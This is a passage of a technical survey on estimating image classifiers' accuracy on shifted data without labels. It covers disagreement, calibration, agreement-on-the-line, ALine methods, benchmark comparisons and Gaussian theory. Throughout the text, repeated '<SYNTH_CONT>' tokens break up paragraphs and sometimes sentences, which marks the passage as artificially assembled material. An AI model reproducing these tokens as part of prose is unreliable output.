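This is positive when most runs are wrong and negative when most, but not all, are right. Suppose that three quarters of runs are right on 800 inputs, every run is right on 100, and every run is wrong on 100. The expected number of errors is 200 + 100 = 300, and the expected number of disagreements is 800 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 300. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate of 30%, even though a third of the errors are unanimous. Calibration is sufficient for this equality, but the ensemble here is far from calibrated, so calibration is not necessary. Jiang and colleagues prove the same with a different example.

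### Calibration where the estimate is needed

Few ensembles are perfectly calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues also show that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement is never larger than the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). The CACE is the absolute difference between the two sides of the calibration condition, summed over all values of q. On CIFAR-10, copies that differed only in starting weights had a gap of 0.030 and an estimated CACE of 0.098, so the bound held but was loose.

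They also tested the equality under shift with PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained pairs of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. The table gives some of the averages.

| Training style | Test style | Test error | Disagreement | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% | 0.06 |
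| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.11 |
| Art | Cartoons | 32.3% | 25.2% | 0.26 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 0.85 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 1.07 |

Disagreement estimates error very well in the first two rows but is misleading in the last two. A user with only unlabeled images would conclude that networks trained on photographs do better on cartoons than networks trained on cartoons do on art, but the photograph-trained networks have more than twice the error. They agreed on 79.0% of cartoons and were right on 32.8%, so an average pair gave the same wrong label to at least 46% of the images.

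In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue that a user cannot determine from the theorem which of these cases applies. Measuring calibration on a new set of inputs requires their true labels, and anyone who has those labels can compute the error directly. Without them, the user has to assume that an ensemble calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about this circularity to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the criticism.

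To test that assumption, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and on the shifted images of CINIC-10. They started with the inputs on which the networks disagreed least. As they added inputs with more disagreement, CACE and two other measures of calibration error rose on both datasets, and the errors were higher overall on CINIC-10. The same happened with ImageNet and PACS. Calibration was therefore worst on inputs with high disagreement, where a user most needs a trustworthy estimate.

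Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theory. Expected agreement is the accuracy the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. They call this the predicted accuracy, so the equality means that predicted and actual accuracy match on average. On this view, calibration is such a strong assumption that the result follows almost immediately, and the theorem does not explain why trained networks come close to being calibrated.

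Their experiment supports the empirical pattern better than it supports the theory. As they admitted inputs with more disagreement, the actual gap between error and disagreement leveled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The calibration measures do not explain this, partly because CACE adds up deviations regardless of sign, while in the gap they can cancel. In the example above where error and disagreement are both 30%, CACE is 0.6 and the gap is zero. A rising CACE therefore removes the guarantee, but the estimate may still be accurate. A user without labels cannot tell whether the deviations cancel.

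### Later evidence

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), three members of the original team, later explained the equality without assuming calibration. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, they examined 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They defined features as the main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer, and matched features across networks by their correlation. A few features appeared in many images, while most were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Images that most networks classified correctly tended to have few features, while the remaining images tended to have many rare features.

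From these observations they built a simplified model in which each input has either a few common features or many rare ones, and each run learns features with a probability that depends on how common they are. In this model, accuracy and agreement have exact formulas, and the equality follows from how the features are distributed. The model also predicts when the equality fails, and the researchers used it to construct natural data distributions that break it. The model offers a reason for the match on ordinary image collections, but it doesn't help a user who knows little about the features of a new set of inputs.

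Another open question was why a single pair of networks gives a good estimate, since the theorem concerns an average over all possible pairs. A likely answer, from Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), is that runs differ very little in their accuracy on the underlying distribution. Jordan trained a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Almost all of this variation was due to chance and specific to those test images. The best quarter of runs on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the underlying distribution had a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs.

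The runs also made nearly independent errors on different images. For instance, 36.2% of runs classified one ambiguous image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both images right; the observed figure was 21.83%. When errors are independent across images, chance differences between runs largely average out over a large test set. With two classes, the same holds for disagreements, so on 10,000 images a disagreement rate of 5% would typically vary by about 0.2 percentage points between pairs of runs.

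Jordan's results also provide an indirect test of the equality itself. For two-class tasks, Jordan proved that class-wise calibration implies

variance of test-set error ≈ error / 2n

where n is the number of test images and accuracy on the underlying distribution hardly varies between runs. In terms of the share s of runs that are right on an image, each image adds s(1 − s) to the variance of the number of errors and 2s(1 − s) to the expected number of disagreements. The variance of the error rate is therefore about disagreement / 2n whether or not the ensemble is calibrated, and Jordan's formula is accurate only if error and disagreement are nearly equal. Jordan tested it on 511 tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and the predictions fit the measured variation with an R² of 0.996. This is strong evidence for the equality on familiar images.

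Training runs differ more from one another on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Jordan leaves the cause open. For networks trained on photographs from PACS, the disagreement rate between pairs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on other photographs and 13.5 points on sketches. The mean rate on sketches was 25.0%, so one pair of networks could easily disagree on 12% of them and another on 38%. Averaging over more pairs would reduce this noise, but the mean is still far below the true error of 71.8%. Baek and colleagues therefore study how agreement changes between familiar and shifted data across many pairs, including pairs with different architectures, rather than reading the error directly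 from disagreement on shifted inputs.

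## Agreement on the line and estimating accuracy without labels

On shifted data, two networks may agree far more often than they are right, as in the PACS sketches. Their agreement can still be informative about accuracy if the shift changes both in the same way. Baek and colleagues tested this by comparing the usual scatter plot of OOD against ID accuracy with a second plot, in which each point is a pair of networks. The second plot shows the pair's agreement on shifted inputs against its agreement on familiar ones. They used probit axes.

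### Two lines that nearly coincide

Wherever OOD accuracy was close to a linear function of ID accuracy, OOD agreement was also close to a linear function of ID agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement did not follow a line where accuracy did not. Baek and colleagues call this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

Their experiments covered more than 20 shifts, with at least 150 networks on most of the main ones. Many of the networks came from the collection of Miller and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 they used 467 networks of 36 designs, and 29 of them had been pretrained on ImageNet. For ImageNet-V2 they used about 50 published networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the fits for the eight main shifts.

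| Shifted test data | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
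| CIFAR-10C Snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue slides) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (camera traps) | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

Baek and colleagues call an R² of at least 0.95 strong and an R² of at most 0.75 weak. They chose these thresholds to separate the eight shifts in the table. Across all their shifts, the two lines gradually move closer together as R² rises.

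To test whether the accuracy and agreement slopes match, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of the six shifts with strong fits, and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope for each subset. The 95% interval of these differences included zero for five shifts. For the sixth, CIFAR-10.2, it ran from −0.120 to −0.030. The test would miss small differences because slopes fitted to ten models vary a lot. On ImageNet-V2, for example, the interval ran from −0.072 to 0.061.

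In the table, the agreement slope is slightly larger than the accuracy slope on all six shifts, and for reasonably accurate networks the agreement line lies slightly above the accuracy line. Estimates of OOD accuracy read from the agreement line will therefore tend to be too high. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives 84% on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line gives 88%. On CIFAR-10.1, they give 87.9% and 88.6%.

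Among the types of model that Baek and colleagues compared, neural networks had the most closely matching lines.

### Why equal error and disagreement do not explain the match

If every pair's disagreement equaled its error both before and after a shift, the lines would match trivially, because each pair's agreement would equal its accuracy.

The equality between accuracy and agreement often fails after a distribution shift, and the theory behind it covers only independent runs of one training procedure. Most pairs in these experiments combine different architectures. Accuracy and agreement differ for most of them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, but the pairs still fall on the line.

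What agreement-on-the-line does imply is a relation between the two gaps. Let a be the common slope and b the common intercept, and take a pair's accuracy to be the average of its two networks' accuracies in probit units. Subtracting the equation for agreement from the equation for accuracy removes b and leaves

OOD accuracy − OOD agreement = a · (ID accuracy − ID agreement)

with all four quantities in probit units. Suppose that two networks each have 95% ID accuracy but agree on only 93% of familiar images. If both quantities follow the accuracy line for fog, accuracy falls to 87.4% and agreement to 84.2%. The gap was 0.17 probit units before the shift and is 0.14 after it. If the gap had been zero before the shift, it would be zero afterwards, so the equality between error and disagreement carries over to the shifted data when the two lines coincide exactly.

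Baek and colleagues rule out another simple explanation, that the networks are all very accurate, because pairs of inaccurate networks also lay on the line. Pairs that include a nearly perfect network would produce matching lines automatically, since a network's agreement with a perfect classifier is exactly its own accuracy.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Fitting a line to accuracy requires labels for shifted inputs, but fitting one to agreement does not. If the two lines coincide, an engineer can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues based two methods on this substitution, ALine-S and ALine-D. Both need a set of networks, held-out labeled inputs from the familiar distribution, and unlabeled inputs from the shifted one.

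The engineer first plots OOD agreement against ID agreement and checks whether the points lie close to a line. If they do, OOD accuracy is probably also close to linear in ID accuracy, and it is reasonable to choose the network with the highest ID accuracy. If the points scatter widely, that choice and the estimates below are not very reliable.

ALine-S then fits a slope a and an intercept b to the agreement of all pairs, by minimizing

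Σ over pairs (i, j) of [ Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement of i and j) − a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement of i and j) − b ]²

and applies the result to each network's ID accuracy:

estimated OOD accuracy = Φ( a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b ).

For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the probit of ID accuracy is 1.645. The agreement line for fog gives an estimate of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19 probit units, or about 88% accuracy. The accuracy line, which requires labels for the foggy images, gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.14, or about 87%, so the label-free estimate is about one percentage point higher.

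ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same ID accuracy, even if their predictions on the shifted inputs are very different. ALine-D also uses each network's own agreement with the others. For network i, let uᵢ be the probit of its ID accuracy and wᵢ the probit of its unknown OOD accuracy. For networks i and j, let sᵢⱼ and tᵢⱼ be the probits of their ID and OOD agreement. If both lines hold with the same slope and intercept, then

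wᵢ = a · uᵢ + b  and  tᵢⱼ = a · sᵢⱼ + b.

Averaging the first equation over the two networks and replacing b with tᵢⱼ − a · sᵢⱼ gives

(wᵢ + wⱼ) / 2 = a · (uᵢ + uⱼ) / 2 + (tᵢⱼ − a · sᵢⱼ).

The engineer can measure or estimate everything on the right-hand side. The last bracket is the intercept that this pair implies. It equals b when the pair lies exactly on the agreement line, so ALine-D and ALine-S give different answers only when some pairs lie off the line.

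One such equation fixes only the average of two unknown values, so ALine-D needs at least three networks. With three, the solution for the first is

w₁ = m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃

where mᵢⱼ is the right-hand side for the pair i, j. If m₁₂ is 1.08, m₁₃ is 1.00 and m₂₃ is 0.94, the three networks have OOD accuracies of 1.14, 1.02 and 0.86 probit units, or about 87%, 85% and 81%. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns (50 networks give 1,225 equations), and ALine-D finds the values that fit them best by least squares.

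Suppose all pairs involving one network fall 0.1 probit units below the agreement line, while every other pair falls on it. ALine-D then lowers that network's estimate by 0.2 units. For the network in the fog example, the estimate would fall from 88% to 84%. This correction is sensible if the network disagrees with the others because it makes more mistakes, but it goes in the wrong direction if the network disagrees because it avoids a mistake that the others share.

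### How accurate the estimates are

Baek and colleagues compared ALine with methods that use one network's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the shifted inputs. Difference of confidences (DoC) starts with ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from familiar to shifted inputs.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labeled familiar inputs to set a threshold on a confidence score, so that the share of these inputs below the threshold equals the network's error rate on them. For a network with 5% error, the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest scores fall below the threshold. If 14% of the shifted inputs fall below it, the estimated accuracy on shifted inputs is 86%. The comparison also included raw agreement, which estimates a pair's average OOD accuracy as its OOD agreement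 rate.

The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points. For the confidence methods, the researchers measured the error with and without first calibrating the network on familiar data, and reported the lower of the two.

| Shifted test data | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
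| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10C Snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 2.57 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1-WILDS (cell images from new experimental batches) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

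The same agreement data give much better accuracy estimates when used to fit the line than when agreement itself is taken as the estimate. On the satellite images, using the line reduces the error from 8.99 points to 1.30. ALine-D's advantage over ATC is much smaller. ATC is clearly more accurate on ImageNet-V2, ties with ALine-D on snow, and is within half a point of it on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, fog and the satellite images. ATC is weakest on inaccurate networks, while ALine-D did about equally well on accurate and inaccurate ones.

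Baek and colleagues argue that ALine has another advantage because a user can check without labels whether agreement is linear, while the confidence methods have no comparable check. The check is useful but can miss errors of several points. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement has an R² of 0.996, high enough to pass any reasonable test, yet the estimates are off by 3.93 points on average. That is about the distance between the two fitted lines for a network with 95% ID accuracy, which a plot of agreement alone cannot show.

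On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, agreement is not linear and the estimates have larger errors, as the check predicts. ALine-D was still the best method on Camelyon17. Its error was almost three points lower than that of ALine-S, which suggests that a network's agreement with the others provides information that ID accuracy does not. On iWildCam, average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

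The approach also extends beyond image classification. Baek and colleagues tested 99 models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages on Amazon product reviews. F1, the usual score for this task, measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. To measure agreement between two models, they used one model's answers as the reference for the other's, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores. Agreement had an R² of 0.94, and ALine-D's estimates of F1 were off by 2.8 points on average.

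### How many networks the method needs

ALine-D often works with fewer than 15 networks, so evaluating one network need not require training hundreds. On fog, its error stayed below 1.8 points for every set size, starting from three networks. On ImageNet-V2, the error began at about 2.5 points and fell slightly as the set grew. On CIFAR-10.1, very small sets gave poor estimates, but the error dropped quickly as Baek and colleagues added networks. Mixing architectures helped on CIFAR-10.1 and fog, but on the satellite images, ten networks of the same architecture did better than ten with different architectures.

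Copies of one network saved during a single training run can also serve as the set of networks. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data, saved a copy after every fifth pass, and treated the copies as separate networks. Agreement between the copies followed nearly the same line as their accuracy, and ALine-D estimated their accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with a mean error of 2.19 points. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, the error was 3.61 points. These errors are larger than the 1.11 and 2.06 points for independently trained networks, but the only extra work is saving and running the copies.

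The copies share their starting weights and most of their training history, so they are not independent samples of what the training data allows. They still follow the line, which is further evidence that the match does not depend on the theory of independent runs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) addresses a related difficulty with networks that start from the same pretrained base.

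### Adapting networks when there is no line

Kim, Sun and colleagues looked for a way to use ALine on shifts where the linear trends do not hold (*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, 2023). Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using unlabeled inputs from the new distribution. One method, TENT, changes the layers that rescale a network's internal values so that its predictions on the new inputs become more confident.

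On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² for accuracy from 0.33 to 0.97 and for agreement from 0.15 to 0.97. It also reduced ALine-D's mean error from 13.46 points to 2.27, and another adaptation method, ETA, reduced it to 1.42. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, ALine's error fell from 10.76 points to 2.34.

On ImageNet images with another kind of noise, adapted networks still lost about 40 points of accuracy, but the loss had become predictable. Adaptation therefore did not create these lines simply by removing the effect of the shift. The resulting estimate applies only to the adapted network, so a hospital that keeps using its original network learns little about that network's accuracy.

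On ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption, however, ALine-D's error was still about 6 points after one simple adaptation method, and on the camera-trap pictures adaptation made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues chose the adaptation settings, such as the learning rate, by picking the adapted network with the highest ID accuracy. On Camelyon17, this gave a network within 0.62 points of the best available on average. But when they varied the learning rate on the corrupted ImageNet images, it gave a network 9.7 points below the best, because networks adapted at very low rates no longer fell on the line.

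Their results for unadapted networks are also less favorable to ALine than the original comparison. Before adaptation, ALine did not have the lowest error on any of the five groups of shifts. Raw agreement was slightly better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (5.45 points against 5.87 for ALine-D), and ATC was better on corrupted ImageNet images (3.95 against 5.95). Fog and snow do not break the lines, but these averages include corruptions that do. The Camelyon17 error of 13.46 points is more than twice the 5.47 that Baek and colleagues found with a different set of networks, so without a line, the size of the error depends heavily on which networks the engineer has.

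### ODP-Bench and the current state of label-free estimation

Comparisons like these depend on the choice of shifts and networks. To compare methods under the same conditions, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by Spearman's rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. It calls a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

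Most methods worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Nine of the ten were effective on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, four on CIFAR-10.1, and none on iWildCam. Earlier studies relied mainly on corruptions, so they made label-free estimation look more reliable than it is.

Only one of the ten methods compares different models with each other. Yu and colleagues call it "Agreement" and credit it to Baek and colleagues. A method called neighborhood invariance instead measures whether a single model gives the same answer when the input changes slightly. The benchmark excludes methods that train additional models, including some that use specially trained ensembles.

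Agreement did better than the general conclusion suggests. By the benchmark's published correlations, it was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets (all four sets of corruptions and 16 of the other 25), the most of any method. ATC was effective on 19, and COTT, which compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix of true labels in the familiar data, on 18. The results vary widely, as the table shows.

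| Dataset | Agreement | ATC | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
| FMoW | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.618 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 |

On Camelyon17, agreement ranked the models roughly in reverse, so a hospital that chose the model with the highest estimate would probably have picked one of the worse ones. In three other datasets, including CelebA and CheXpert (chest X-rays), a spurious correlation holds for most of the training data but fails for the group tested. No method worked on CelebA, and only one worked on each of the other two, because models can be confidently wrong in the same way. Small test groups alone don't explain these failures,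 since agreement still had correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 when Yu and colleagues evaluated each PACS category separately.

Rank correlation does not measure the size of the errors. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still score 1. When the slope is positive, ALine-S estimates always rise with ID accuracy, so ALine-S ranks models exactly as ID accuracy does, and rank correlation cannot show what it adds. Ranking by ID accuracy would therefore be the natural baseline for an agreement method, but it is not among the ten methods.

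It is also uncertain how far the results of *ODP-Bench* bear on the match between the lines. The paper lists Agreement as a method that uses agreement-on-the-line, but in its discussion it attributes the method's success to disagreement being equal to error, which is a different basis for an estimate. One of the paper's results does fit the earlier evidence that calibration is not necessary. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, yet agreement ranked models better on RxRx1 (0.979 against 0.926).

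Most newer methods take other approaches. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from a single network's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, by learning which regions of the output space contain correct predictions. One version had an error of 1.22 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 4.19 on CIFAR-10.2, while another had 2.83 and 0.61, so a user without labels would not know which version to prefer.

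Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can rise when predictions are consistently wrong. Their method, FRAP, therefore compares a network's predictions with a reference that combines them with those of CLIP, a model trained on much broader data. FRAP's average error over 18 test sets was 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for COTT, about 8.5 for ATC and 14.87 for raw disagreement. The comparison does not include ALine, so the poor result for raw disagreement does not show how well that line-based method would have done.

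FRAP may also depend less on outside knowledge than its design suggests. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, still below ATC's. Treating CLIP's labels as the truth gave an error of 10.32 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy probably comes from its final step, which sets a threshold on labeled familiar data as ATC does.

Methods based on agreement can also be expensive because they may require an organization to train several models solely for evaluation, as Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Evaluate*. They instead train an evaluator on a pool of models whose accuracies under many shifts are known, then apply it to new models. Training the evaluator still requires labels, and the evaluator has to generalize to both a new model and a new shift.

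Agreement is easy to measure, however, when several suitable models already exist. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three language models to infer people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, the models' agreement rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. A researcher with names from a new population could check how often the models agree on an unlabeled sample to see whether the task looks feasible. This use compares the same models across populations, whereas ALine compares many models on a single shift. It needs no fitted line because it provides only a rough warning, not an accuracy estimate.

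No label-free method can estimate accuracy correctly under every shift, because two populations could have the same unlabeled inputs but different true labels. The method would give both the same estimate, which would be wrong for at least one of them if their true accuracies differ. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on the problem has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change originates. A common assumption is that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same while the mix of inputs changes. ALine instead assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line, so its reliability depends on whether that holds for the given shift and training procedure.

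## Why the lines appear and when they should coincide

We can estimate accuracy from the agreement line only if accuracy and agreement follow the same line. In a simple mathematical model of classification, accuracy falls exactly on a line under any shift that only rescales the data. Agreement falls on that same line only if the models' mistakes also overlap by the right amount.

### Two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier

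Miller and colleagues derive the accuracy line for a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class y follow a normal distribution with center yμ and covariance σ²Σ. Here σ sets the size of the spread, and Σ sets its shape, meaning which of the d numbers vary most and which vary together.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score wᵀx, and predicts the class from the score's sign. It is right whenever y · wᵀx is positive. That quantity is normal with mean wᵀμ and standard deviation σ√(wᵀΣw), so

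acc(w) = Φ( wᵀμ / (σ√(wᵀΣw)) ).

The probit of accuracy is therefore the ratio in the parentheses, the strength of the signal divided by the noise. If a shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, it multiplies this ratio by α/γ for every possible w:

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc).

All linear classifiers then lie on one line with slope α/γ, regardless of how they were trained. If the spread doubles and the centers stay fixed, the slope is 0.5, and classifiers with accuracies of 97.7% and 84% fall to 84% and 69%, respectively.

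This line has an intercept of zero because a classifier with 50% accuracy on a balanced two-class task stays at 50%. The derivation does not explain why the fitted lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have intercepts of about −0.2 to −0.3.

The class centers can also move in a new direction without destroying the line, provided the direction has nothing to do with the classifiers. Suppose μ′ = αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1 and the spread is the same in all directions. Miller and colleagues prove a bound on a classifier's distance from the line, which at 95% probability comes to about

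2.7 · β / (γσ√d).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so moving the centers along it barely changes the score. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, the bound is 0.14 probit units for d = 100 and 0.004 for d = 100,000. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbor classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

The argument fails if Δ depends on the models. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a direction that lowers the accuracy of some much more than others. Pretraining data may also contain information about Δ, in which case pretrained models can lie above the line.

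A change in the shape of the covariance breaks the line as well. Suppose one feature has class centers at ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has centers at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier using only the first feature and one using only the second are both 97.7% accurate. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 96.8% and the second's to 68.6%. Noise proportional to each feature's standard deviation would lower both accuracies equally. Under the model, the trend is weak on CIFAR-10 images with independent pixel noise because the noise changes the shape of the covariance.

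*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) proves a related result for a family of shifts. Two models with the same expected loss on familiar data also have the same expected loss on shifted data, regardless of the loss function, training-set size or amount of label noise used in training. The relation is exact only in the limit of many dimensions.

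### Models that fail on the same inputs

The line can also be explained without assuming Gaussian data. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the observation that a better model is rarely wrong where a worse one is right. They call the probability of this the dominance probability. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. If models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made independent errors, the dominance probability would be 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%.

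Suppose the dominance probability is zero for three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of inputs, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on another 10%. If a shift changes the size of both 10% groups by the same factor, and the models remain ordered, the three accuracies stay on a line. If the three groups instead become 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. So the explanation also requires a limit on how much the shift changes the sizes of these groups.

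Mania and Sra measured this limit for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. For every set of three models, they examined each pattern of right and wrong answers except all right and all wrong. A pattern with probability p on ImageNet had probability between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008 on ImageNet-V2. For perfectly ordered models with the accuracies above, these limits keep the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models' errors are independent, a shift within the same limits can put the middle model 16.3 points off that line.

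Real models are only approximately ordered. If the dominance probability can reach 5%, the middle model may be 8.4 points off the line, or 4.2 if one places the line to minimize the largest error. For the 66 models, the largest error was 4.4 points for the line fitted to raw accuracies and 1.0 for the probit line. The argument therefore explains a roughly straight trend, but not how well the probit line fits. Two joined line segments on raw axes fit almost as well as the probit line (an R² of 0.997 against 0.998), and Mania and Sra suggest that the probit's success may be partly due to chance.

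The guarantee is much weaker for CIFAR-10.1, where some rare patterns became well over twice as common. Mania and Sra also leave open why models are so similar. The cause could be the training data, the kinds of model people use, or something else.

Similar errors help to keep accuracy on a line, but too much similarity moves agreement off it. With two classes, models with accuracies a ≤ b agree at a rate of

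1 − (b − a) − 2 · (dominance probability).

Two perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 80% and 90% therefore agree on 90% of inputs. A shift with α/γ = 0.6 lowers their accuracies to 69% and 78%. If they remain perfectly ordered, their agreement rises to 91%, whereas the accuracy line maps 90% to 78%.

### The similarity score

How much overlap is right? Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) answer this for the Gaussian task in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probit accuracies of two linear classifiers. Within a class, the two classifiers' scores are jointly normal, and their correlation ρ is the similarity score. Geometrically, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors after multiplying each by Σ^(1/2), which stretches directions in which the data vary more. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are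 wrong, so

agreement = Φ₂(x₁, x₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−x₁, −x₂; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the joint cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ.

Let m = α/γ be the slope of the accuracy line. A rescaling shift multiplies x₁ and x₂ by m but leaves ρ unchanged, because Σ stays the same. Agreement follows the accuracy line if the shift also multiplies the probit of agreement by m. This isn't guaranteed, because the probit inverts Φ but not Φ₂.

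The table works through the formula for two classifiers whose accuracy falls from 84.1% to 72.6% under a shift with m = 0.6.

| Similarity ρ | Agreement before | Agreement after | Value on the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 60.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 83.0% | 75.8% |

At ρ = 0.25, agreement is within a point of the accuracy line. At ρ = 0.8, agreement falls by less than five points while accuracy falls by more than eleven, so an accuracy estimate based on agreement would be much too high.

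The right value of ρ depends on the classifiers' accuracies. Two classifiers with 50% accuracy agree at a rate of 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π both before and after the shift. The accuracy line leaves only a 50% rate unchanged, so ρ must be zero. For more accurate pairs, the right value is higher. If one classifier is perfect, any possible ρ works, because agreement with it equals the other's accuracy.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter searched numerically for every combination of m and ρ that keeps agreement within 0.05 probit units of the accuracy line, for accuracies between 50% and 97.7%. When m is above 0.8, a fairly wide range of ρ works. As the shift grows and m falls, the range narrows and moves toward zero. The simple polynomial they fit to this range is only a rough guide. For the pair in the table, it puts the center of the range at 0.17, while direct calculation and a more complicated formula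 in their appendix both give about 0.3.
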